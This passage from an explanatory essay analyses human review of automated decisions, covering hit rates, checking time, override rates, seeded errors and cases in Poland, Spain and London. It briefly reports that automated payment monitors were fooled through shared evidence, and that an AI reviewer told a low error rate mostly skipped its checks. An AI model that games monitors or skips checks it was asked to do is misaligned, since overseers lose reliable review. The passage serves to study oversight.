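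An aid can also direct people to the statements most worth checking. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 18 people to choose and check five statements in a long AI-written text. With U-Lens, they saw a ranked list of doubtful details, the reason for each doubt and a suggested way to check it. In the comparison condition, each sentence had only a label for low, medium or high support. People took 2.65 minutes per check with U-Lens and 3.52 minutes with the labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on error-free statements with U-Lens and 1.75 with the labels.

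By those averages, people checked about twice as many real errors per minute with U-Lens as with the labels. Once they had chosen a statement, they judged it correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% of the time with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Since nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens was wrong, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

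Marking details saved time, but people who relied on the marks could miss any error that the aid had missed, as could a radiologist who looks only at an AI's marks. One participant admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and several others felt that jumping between marked details made the whole text harder to follow.

### Aids that only add trust

An explanation can feel like evidence without helping a reviewer check the recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses. Its explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice.

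If those figures are percentage points and don't change with the AI's reliability, the explanations help laypeople overall only if the AI is right more than 62% of the time. Above that level, average accuracy rises even though people become more likely to accept a wrong answer. An organisation that measured only average accuracy could conclude that its reviewers were checking better when they were just agreeing with the AI more often.

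*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different aids for people judging whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI also rated each sentence, and the researchers concentrated on 280 that it was unsure about, of which it rated only 60.5% correctly. Some people worked alone, some saw the web searches and quotations that the second AI had gathered, and others also saw its reasoning and ratings. Raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or just over four minutes per sentence.

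If we treat the AI's rating as the proposal, people working alone disagreed with 62% of its wrong ratings and 29% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. With the searches and quotations, they disagreed with 64% and 21%, and d′ rose to 1.2. The evidence made people less likely to disagree with the AI when it was right, without making them more likely to agree when it was wrong.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and ratings disagreed with only 14% of its correct ratings. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not clearly better. If their overall accuracy equalled that of unaided people, they disagreed with only about 40% of the AI's wrong ratings, and their d′ was still between 0.8 and 0.9. On that estimate, the fuller display shifted the criterion towards acceptance but did not change sensitivity, despite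 several on-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the raters had gained experience, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, showing the searches and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and adding the AI's reasoning, ratings and confidence now made raters less accurate than working alone. The raters had probably learned to find the evidence themselves, so the display mainly added the AI's opinion.

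## What a quick review of an automated decision is worth

Even if a caseworker can tell wrong benefit decisions from right ones better than chance in a two-minute review, the review may not be worth the time. That depends on what happens as a result of the verdict.

The value of information is the most that someone should pay to learn something before making a decision. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966 with the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids was twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs. If the company knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid slightly less and win, or stay out. Knowing its own costs would change its bid only a little.

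Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing. In a later example that Howard co-wrote, someone must permit, restrict or ban a chemical that may cause cancer. Knowing people's exact exposure would be worth $0.4 million, but an imperfect exposure test would be worth nothing, because restricting the chemical is the best choice whatever the result.

A review is worth something only if one of its possible findings would change what happens to the case. If the money is gone and nobody can recover it, or if the caseworker has no power to overrule the computer, even a perfect verdict can't change the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists evidence, time, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome among the things a reviewer needs.

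### The value of one review

If the office acts on every verdict, the average value of reviewing a case is

q × h × B − (1 − q) × f × W − T

The first term is the benefit of rejecting wrong decisions. It is the product of the error rate q, the hit rate h and B, the loss avoided each time. The second term is the harm from rejecting right decisions, where f is the false-alarm rate and W is the loss from each wrong rejection. T is the cost of the reviewer's time.

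Suppose the computer decides 5% of claims wrongly. The caseworker spends five minutes on each file, catches 80% of the wrong decisions and rejects 10% of the right ones. Catching an error saves £300. Rejecting a right decision does £150 of harm, because the claimant waits weeks for money they are owed. Five minutes of the caseworker's time costs £2.50.

The errors caught are worth 0.05 × 0.80 × £300, or £12 per file, while the wrong rejections cost 0.95 × 0.10 × £150, or £14.25. Including £2.50 for the caseworker's time, each review loses £4.75 on average, even though the caseworker distinguishes errors from correct decisions fairly well (d′ = 2.1).

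This seems to conflict with Howard's theory, in which free information never has a negative value because its recipient can always ignore it. But this office acts on every rejection, however weak the evidence, and right decisions are so common that most rejections are mistakes.

The caseworker could fix this without becoming better at spotting errors. Right decisions are 19 times as common as wrong ones, and rejecting a right decision does half as much harm as missing an error. The caseworker should therefore reject a decision only when the evidence is at least 9.5 times as likely to appear if the decision is wrong as if it is right. With the same d′, this stricter threshold lowers the hit rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 1.7%. Each review is then worth about £2.60 after paying for the caseworker's time.

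The error rate matters just as much. If the computer were wrong about 10% of claims, the original caseworker, using the same criterion, would add £8 per file. So a reviewer who was useful when an office installed its software can become harmful when the software improves, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

The hit rate in the formula also has to be measured on the errors that reach the reviewer. Suppose an automatic filter first removes 90 of every 100 errors. A caseworker who could have caught 80 of the original 100 might catch only 3 of the remaining 10, if the errors the filter misses are also hard for the caseworker to catch. Wang and colleagues make the same point about combining any two checks, that the second is worth only what it catches among the errors the first missed.

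They also cite a study of automated monitors that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way to fool the monitors exploited evidence that several of them shared. A rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

### How long to keep looking

So far the hit rate has been a fixed number, but it depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo models checking as a search, using a law of detection from Bernard Koopman's 1946 report on search for the US Navy. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is

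1 − exp(−t/κ)

An error takes R minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and c minutes of somebody's work later if the checker misses it. In the model, a draft has at most one error that matters, and the checker raises no false alarms and decides beforehand how long to spend.

The last minute of a check that lasts t minutes finds an error with a probability of about (q/κ) × exp(−t/κ), and each find saves c − R minutes. The checker should stop when that minute saves only a minute on average. Solving for t gives the best checking time:

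t = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find (κ = 5), ten minutes to repair (R = 10) and ten hours to sort out if nobody catches it (c = 600). Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Machine's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
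|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5.0 |

The last column hardly changes. As the machine's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the work gets much faster but no more accurate, because a sensible checker responds by checking less. Someone who kept checking each draft for 12.3 minutes after the error rate fell from 10% to 2% would let through fewer than 2 errors per 1,000 drafts, but the extra eight minutes per draft would save only about four minutes of later work.

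Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and the number of errors that escape. If the machine linked each figure to its source and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 5% error rate would fall from 8.9 to 6.2 minutes, and half as many errors would escape.

The escape rate stays exactly constant only under certain assumptions. Lijo calculates that if the checker stops at the first error instead of reading to the end, slightly more errors escape as the machine improves, from 6.0 per 1,000 drafts at an error rate of 30% to 8.4 at 2%. The escape rate also changes if the detection curves have a different shape.

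An office also can't assume that its machine is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the office would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Who pays for a missed error?

The best checking time depends on c, which may differ between the person who checks and the organisation. Suppose the benefits office loses 600 minutes to each escaped error, but the caseworker loses only 60, to an awkward meeting and some extra paperwork. For the caseworker, q† is then 5/50, or 10%. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the caseworker does best by checking nothing, while the office would want nearly nine minutes spent checking each file.

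*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a broader model, where a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or accept the AI's result without checking it. Workers in the model choose what suits them best, and they are neither biased nor mistaken about the AI. Some still produce worse results for their employer than they did before they had the AI.

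Workers can stop checking abruptly. A slight difference in how well two workers verify may lead them to completely different choices, because it can be enough to make another way of working more attractive. An employer who watches for a gradual decline in checking might therefore notice no change until a worker stops checking.

### What over-trust costs

People can also check too little because they overestimate the machine's accuracy. In Lijo's example, the machine is wrong 10% of the time, but the checker believes the error rate is 1%. The checker then spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3 and misses ten times as many errors.

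Measured time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs. After counting the extra errors, the total loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, provided they still do some checking.

Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A checker who overestimates it tenfold loses only a net 7 minutes per draft. If an office is unsure how reliable its software is, it should therefore lean towards checking too much.

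Lijo's October 2026 experiment with an AI reviewer tested part of this theory. The reviewer could look up any of nine figures in a brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more on average as that rate rose. But in 96% of reviews, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked everything in just over half of reviews, and from 10% upwards, in all of them. The formula for the best time predicts a gradual increase, so it described the average but not what the reviewer did with individual briefs.

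Partial checks would have had some value. In a separate part of the experiment, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

The harm from over-trust was clearer. By the time values in its instructions, the AI reviewer that was told the error rate was a tenth of its true value saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors because it didn't look up those lines. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the claimed error rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

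The experiment tested one AI model that had explicit prices, so it provides no direct evidence about people. It also couldn't test whether the number of missed errors stays the same when the machine improves. Koopman's law describes a search that is never quite complete, but the brief had only nine figures, and looking up all nine caught every error.

### All cases briefly, or some properly?

In Lijo's model, the first second of checking is the most productive. But someone reviewing a case file may learn nothing in the first seconds because they are still finding the relevant page. The best strategy changes when the model includes δ, the minimum time a review needs to add information.

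Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 seconds for 100 cases. The reviewer needs 8 seconds to get oriented in each case (δ), and then an average of 20 seconds to find an error (κ). The table compares ways to divide the time if the reviewer picks cases to read at random and accepts the rest unread. The last column shows the results if δ were zero.

| Seconds per case | Cases checked | Errors found, δ = 8 seconds | Errors found, δ = 0 |
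|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 12.5 | 80 | 16% | 37% |
| 25 | 40 | 23% | 29% |
| 50 | 20 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

A reviewer who has 1,000 seconds for 100 cases can give each one 10 seconds. If each case takes 8 seconds of preparation, only 200 seconds in total are left to look for errors. Checking 40 cases for 25 seconds each leaves 680 seconds. That more than doubles the number of errors found, although the reviewer never opens the other 60 cases.

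Without the 8-second delay, reviewing every case briefly would be the better strategy, because each extra second spent on a case would be less productive than the one before.

In this example, a 23.6-second check finds the most errors per second. Anything shorter is a poor choice even when time is plentiful. If the benefit of a 15-second check outweighs the time it takes, a 23.6-second check has a larger net benefit. If neither is worthwhile, the reviewer should accept the case without opening it. The shortest check worth doing here is therefore about three times as long as the shortest check that adds any information.

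The caseworker has 126 seconds for each of 200 files. If it takes 90 seconds to reach the relevant pages and another three minutes on average to find an error there, reviewing every file catches 18% of the errors. Spending the same total time on 103 files picked at random, just over four minutes each, catches 30%.

An office that does this needs to record the other 97 files as unreviewed. The caseworker in an earlier example had a similar routine, accepting 120 files after two seconds each and reading 80 properly, but the log listed all 200 as reviewed.

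### Choosing by risk

The office can do better than random selection if it can predict which cases are likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 40 of the 100 cases, and they contain 80% of the errors. Checking those 40 for 25 seconds each finds 46% of all errors, twice as many as checking 40 random cases for the same time.

The size of the possible loss matters too. A 1% chance of a £5,000 mistake deserves more attention than a 10% chance of a £50 one, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends directing attention to decisions with greater potential impact. The time each case takes also matters. A file that is twice as likely to be wrong but takes twice as long to check is no better a choice than an ordinary one. The reviewer should start with the cases where a minute of checking prevents the most harm.

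How predictable a machine's errors are may matter more than how many it makes. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. One plausible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

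Selection by risk can also do worse than random selection. If an office checks only the cases its software is least confident about, nobody will see the mistakes the software makes with confidence. If the 40 flagged cases contained only 30% of the errors, checking them would find 17% of all errors, compared with 23% for random selection. Applicants who learn what triggers a flag may also learn to avoid it.

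The office can notice these failures only if it also checks some unflagged cases. In the example where the flags work well, though, moving 8 of the 40 checks to randomly chosen unflagged cases reduces the share of errors found from 46% to 38%.

### More cases than time

None of these strategies creates more reviewer time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the basic limit as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Reviewing 200 files at just over four minutes each takes about 13.6 hours. The caseworker has seven hours, so they can properly review only about half of the files.

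A manager can always make the inequality true on paper by lowering L. Naito cites research showing that when patent examiners receive promotions that cut their time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

Naito is most concerned about institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals, because AI lets people produce more material with less effort. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

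An office with twice the capacity it needs will run out in 2.6 years if its workload grows by 30% a year. Doubling the staff adds another 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate to 15% from the start would let the original staff keep up for five years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work an institution accepts for review, measured by countable features such as pages and patent claims, and making anything above the limit wait.

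The conclusion that hiring only postpones the problem depends on the workload growing by a larger percentage each year than capacity. Naito assumes growth rates instead of estimating them, and excludes settings such as a hospital department that controls its own caseload. Queues also harm some of the people waiting in them. Naito argues that a right to submit something is not a right to have it processed immediately, which may be reasonable for a patent application but is harder to accept for someone waiting for money to pay rent.

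Reviewers may have enough time to check a decision and still not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight people actually carry out, which may fall short of that capacity because of cost or negligence. When AI agents produce work faster than people can check it, the shortfall in oversight can be hard to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

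### Reasons to review that the formula leaves out

A review can prevent errors without finding any. Suppose a contractor types claimants' details into the system and knows that the office might check any file. If this makes the contractor more careful and the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, there are 10 fewer errors in every 1,000 files. At £300 per error, that saves £3,000. The formula for a single review leaves out this saving because the errors never happened. Huang and colleagues point to a body of economic research on how to use costly audits for this purpose.

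Deterrence is a better reason to check some files thoroughly than to glance at all of them, because a contractor who never hears about a mistake will eventually stop worrying about the checks. It also works only on people who can change what they do. The company that supplies the software might take more care if it knows a caseworker is checking, but this won't change how a fixed set of eligibility rules decides a case.

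Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit should be able to find out who is responsible for the decision and get that person to correct it. But a reviewer who had ten seconds to sign can't take much responsibility for the decision, even if the claimant knows their name. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. An official who is responsible for the whole system, and can reopen cases or switch it off, would be more useful to claimants than 200 hurried signatures.

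The right to be heard is harder to put into the formula. Many people think that someone facing a serious loss is owed a chance to give their side to a person who listens, even if it rarely changes the result. If they are right, an office can't refuse a hearing because the expected saving is only £2, or grant hearings to a random half of the people who ask. A hearing may also uncover errors that reading the file would miss. For example, the claimant can explain that the income on the payslip belongs to someone else with the same name.

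## What agreement rates can and cannot show

An office that has never measured its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates can still use its log of their verdicts to calculate the agreement rate, the share of proposals they accept. A high agreement rate alone doesn't show that people are rubber-stamping a machine's decisions, though auditors and journalists often cite it as evidence of this. A reviewer who reads every file can have the same 97% agreement rate as one who reads none.

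### Two reviewers who agree 97.2% of the time

A reviewer who overrides a proposal is rejecting either a wrong one or a right one. Wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects make up qh of the total, and right proposals that the reviewer rejects make up (1 − q)f. The rest are agreements:

agreement rate = 1 − [qh + (1 − q)f]

The log supplies the number on the left, but the right side has three unknowns, so very different reviewers can produce the same rate.

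Suppose two caseworkers, Anna and Ben, each review 10,000 benefit decisions, of which 5% are wrong. Anna reads the files, distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones fairly well (d′ = 2), and rejects 1% of the right ones. Ben rejects 2.8% of the decisions at random.

| | Overrides | Wrong decisions rejected | Right decisions rejected | Wrong decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 281 | 186 (37%) | 95 | 314 |
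| Ben | 281 | 14 (2.8%) | 267 | 486 |

Both agree with the computer 97.2% of the time, but Anna catches 13 times as many errors.

### What a low override rate rules out

The override rate does support one firm conclusion. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they reject, so

h ≤ override rate / q

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer overrides six. Even if all six overrides are justified, the reviewer has caught 12% of the errors and let 44 through.

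This limit applies to the hit rate, not to sensitivity. A reviewer who rejects 11% of wrong decisions and 0.05% of right ones also overrides 0.6% of files, and has a d′ of about 2, like Anna. This reviewer can recognise errors but rejects a decision only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. A low override rate can therefore prove that a review stops few errors, but not that nobody is reading the files.

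The limit depends on q, which most offices don't know. They can still calculate what a claim about their reviewers implies about the machine's error rate. If reviewers override 0.6% of decisions, an office that claims they catch at least half of the errors is also committed to claiming that the machine is wrong no more than 1.2% of the time.

### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the profile the software produced. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles.

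Nearly half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so the low rate can't be explained by counsellors not knowing about it. Anyone who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. Staff also lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If a counsellor notices a wrong profile but is afraid to change it, the log entry is the same as if they had noticed nothing.

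The log also omits decisions that counsellors made before the profile appeared. For example, the form had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work, so some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Counsellors who can influence the result through the answers they choose have less need to override it.

No one has established q for this system, and it may not have a meaningful value. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the developers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. There was no sound standard for deciding which profile was right. The bound therefore gives only conditional answers. If 5% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. If they corrected half, the software was right at least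 98.8% of the time, which is hard to believe given those findings.

### Spain's risk scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, so it may not describe what officers do now.

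Here too, q is not public. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Even with complete records, it would be hard to judge whether a single risk score was right, because a woman with a high score may escape further violence through police protection and one with a low score may escape it by luck.

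The table shows the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught in each country, for different values of q.

| If this share of proposals was wrong | Poland, 0.58% overridden | Spain, 5% overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | no limit |
| 5% | 12% | no limit |
| 10% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 25% |

The Spanish figure can rule something out only if more than 5% of the scores are wrong. A change in the rate might be more informative than its level. According to the audit's text, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, although the sample was not representative. The formula doesn't depend on how busy an officer is, so if the cases are similar, officers who feel overworked must be correcting fewer wrong scores, leaving more right scores alone, or both.

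### Newer cases

London's police, unusually, publish a count of wrong proposals. Their facial recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. In the year to September 2025, the system falsely flagged 10 people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes and arrested no one.

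If leaving someone alone counts as rejecting the alert, the hit rate was 4 out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 69%. Officers might instead have lost sight of someone they meant to stop. If letting someone go after a conversation also counts, the hit rate was 100%. The figures don't include correct alerts that officers wrongly dismissed, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Some mistaken alerts also take longer than five minutes to resolve. The South East Londoner reports that officers held one wrongly identified man for 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents.

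The relevant q is the share of alerts that are false, because officers have no proposal to review when a face triggers no alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, or 0.0004%, but that figure counts faces that triggered no alert. The South East Londoner puts q at 0.56% in 2025. With so few errors, the bound would restrict the hit rate only if officers overrode fewer than about one alert in 180.

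A low agreement rate can also mislead. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies that an AI had drafted to patients' messages. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and someone who never intended to reply did not reject the draft because of its contents. The low rate therefore does not by itself show severe scrutiny. The share of faulty drafts is unknown, and with more than 80% of drafts unused, the bound would not constrain the result at any plausible value of q.

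### Planting errors

An office can measure h directly by placing known mistakes among the real files. It might take a file whose decision it has verified, change the decision to a wrong one, and put the file in the caseworker's queue. The share of these altered files that the caseworker rejects is an estimate of h, and the share of verified correct decisions that they reject is an estimate of f. Someone must intercept the altered decisions before they reach a claimant.

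Airports use a version of this called threat image projection. As the EDPS describes it, software adds fictional threats to the X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners must respond at once, and they then learn whether they caught the item. Since almost every real bag is harmless, the share of real bags that a screener flags approximates f well.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained seeded errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to fix each error, which gives hit rates of 25–35%. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

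Counting edits would have overstated how many errors these reviews caught. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. They edited the other 55–65%, about twice the share that they corrected. A physician who softens the tone of a reply but leaves in the wrong advice has overridden the draft without catching the error.

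For the same reason, a test should ask reviewers why they rejected something. When Chen and colleagues had AI models review restaurant recommendations, the models named the broken requirement in 98.1% of their correct rejections. Chen and colleagues could thus rule out that the models were rejecting almost everything and catching errors by accident.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for measuring whether they catch errors. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the AI's drafts safe. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing an AI programmer felt confident even though they missed defects that caused no visible failure. The participants had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

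### How many seeded errors are enough?

A handful of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate. To estimate h to within a margin of E, in either direction and with 95% confidence, an office needs about

n = 3.84 × h(1 − h)/E²

seeded errors. The number is largest when h is one half. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 96 seeded errors, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. The next table gives the intervals for a reviewer who catches 80% of them.

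| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

About 100 files with known errors are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If one file in every hundred is seeded with an error, a caseworker who reviews 200 files a day will take 50 working days to review 100 seeded files. Without seeding, the office would have to check about 2,000 files in full to find 100 natural errors, if 5% of files contain one.

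An office can collect enough verdicts faster by pooling results from several caseworkers, but because people differ, ten verdicts from one person provide less information about the whole team than one verdict from each of ten people. If each person contributes m verdicts and the correlation between verdicts from the same person is r, the effective sample size is the number of verdicts divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, 100 verdicts are worth about 53 independent ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, found that its own result on planted defects no longer held after correcting for this kind of clustering. The physicians' test has a similar weakness, because its 80 verdicts on faulty drafts concern only four errors.

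### Are seeded errors like real ones?

A seeded error may be easier to catch than a real one. The person who invents it will probably choose something clearly wrong, while the machine's own mistakes may be in the files that people find hardest.

Suppose half of the files are easy and half are hard. The machine gets 1% of the easy files wrong and 9% of the hard ones, for an average of 5%. The caseworker misses 10% of the errors in easy files and 70% of those in hard ones. If the office splits its seeded errors evenly between easy and hard files, the caseworker misses 40% of them. But 90% of the machine's errors are in hard files, so the caseworker misses 64% of the real ones.

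In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring this gap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. In the example, the ratio is 0.64/0.40, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer catches both kinds of error equally well. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error and again whenever the machine changes. An office that has collected enough of the machine's past mistakes could also plant those in later reviews, with new names and dates.

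Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded files. If every one has a claimant called Smith or an unusually neat payslip, they can score well without checking anything else. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

Seeding errors also changes the hit rate it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding enough errors to get a quick estimate will probably make reviewers more alert than usual. More than a fifth of the drafts in the physicians' test contained errors, which might have raised their hit rate, although knowing that no real patient would read the replies might have lowered it. Airports insert fictional threats partly to make screeners more alert, but a hit rate measured while screeners expect these threats may not hold after the airport stops inserting them.

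### Recording an answer first

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. If the purpose is to measure reviews, they need to do this on only a sample of files.

Suppose a caseworker's first answer differs from the computer's on 15% of the sample, but they override the computer on only 0.6%. They accepted the computer's answer in 96% of the disagreements. This doesn't show who was right, but at least one answer must be wrong whenever the two differ, so the two error rates add up to at least 15%. If the office checks only the caseworker's first answers and finds that 10% were wrong, the computer must be wrong at least 5% of the time, and the final reviews caught at most 12% of its errors.

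### Auditing verdicts

An office can also have a specialist re-examine some of the files that reviewers have approved, as Worledge and colleagues did with the default judgments in Los Angeles.

Audits of approvals need large samples. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a second AI model re-examined 40 verdicts and agreed with all of them. According to the paper, this result is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 7%, and the two models may share the same mistakes. Similarly, if a specialist found no errors in 40 approved benefit decisions, the error rate among approvals could still be higher than the computer's original error rate of 5%.

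A small sample of rejected files can distinguish the reviewers better than a small sample of approved ones. About 66% of the decisions that Anna rejects are wrong, compared with 5% of those that Ben rejects. A specialist who re-examined 20 rejected files from each would expect to find 13 wrong decisions among those Anna rejected and one among those Ben rejected, which is enough to tell the reviewers apart. Among the files they approved, 3.2% of Anna's and 5% of Ben's are wrong, and the specialist would need about 2,000 files from each to detect that difference reliably.

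Estimating the hit rate, h, still requires checking approvals. If the specialist checked all of Anna's rejections and 300 of her approvals, and found 10 errors among those approvals, Anna's hit rate could be between about 24% and 51%.

The EDPS warns that this kind of audit happens after the decision has taken effect and does not protect people whose files are outside the sample. It recommends checking high-risk cases more often. An office that does this must give those cases less weight when it estimates the overall error rate, or the estimate will be too high.

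### Does time rise with difficulty?

People usually take longer to decide when the evidence is weak, so a reviewer who reads the files should spend more time on the difficult ones. If a 40-page file with conflicting payslips takes no longer than a four-page file with one payslip, the reviewer is probably ignoring most of the longer file. Someone other than the reviewer has to rate the difficulty, because a reviewer's own rating may only reflect how long they took.

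The logs needed for this test usually exist already, but the result is only suggestive. Review times can rise simply because long files take longer to scroll through. They can also stay flat for a legitimate reason, for example if the date that decides each case is always in the same place on page 1. A reviewer may also work carefully on the hard files and still get them wrong.

### Targets and accurate machines

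A manager worried by a low override rate may set a minimum, but reviewers can meet it without getting better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose the office tells Anna and Ben to override 5% of decisions. Anna can comply by demanding less evidence. She then catches about 52% of errors instead of 37%, but rejects about 240 right decisions in every 10,000 instead of 95. Ben can comply by rejecting 5% of decisions at random, which catches 5% of errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. It gives a similar warning about counting complaints, since people may not know how to object or may be afraid to.

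The right override rate also depends on how often the machine is wrong. According to the South East Londoner, 87.5% of London's facial recognition alerts were false in 2020. A perfect reviewer would have rejected seven out of eight alerts that year, but only about one in 180 in 2025. A minimum override rate of 5% would have been far too low in 2020 and would have forced officers to reject correct alerts in 2025.

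Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is too strict for small numbers of files. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 files, there is an 82% chance that a day's 200 files contain no errors, and the caseworker is then right to approve them all. After 50 such days, the files will have contained about ten errors, and a caseworker who still hasn't overridden anything will have missed them all.

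## How review turns into default approval

A caseworker who has approved 10,000 benefit decisions without an override probably read the first few files carefully. At some point the review may have turned into default approval, in which a reviewer accepts wrong proposals about as often as right ones. Accepting is usually the easiest way to clear a file, so the reviewer accepts nearly everything, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both close to zero.

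Leniency, well-founded trust and tiredness can all leave much the same log of verdicts, and they call for different remedies.

### What else could explain the approvals?

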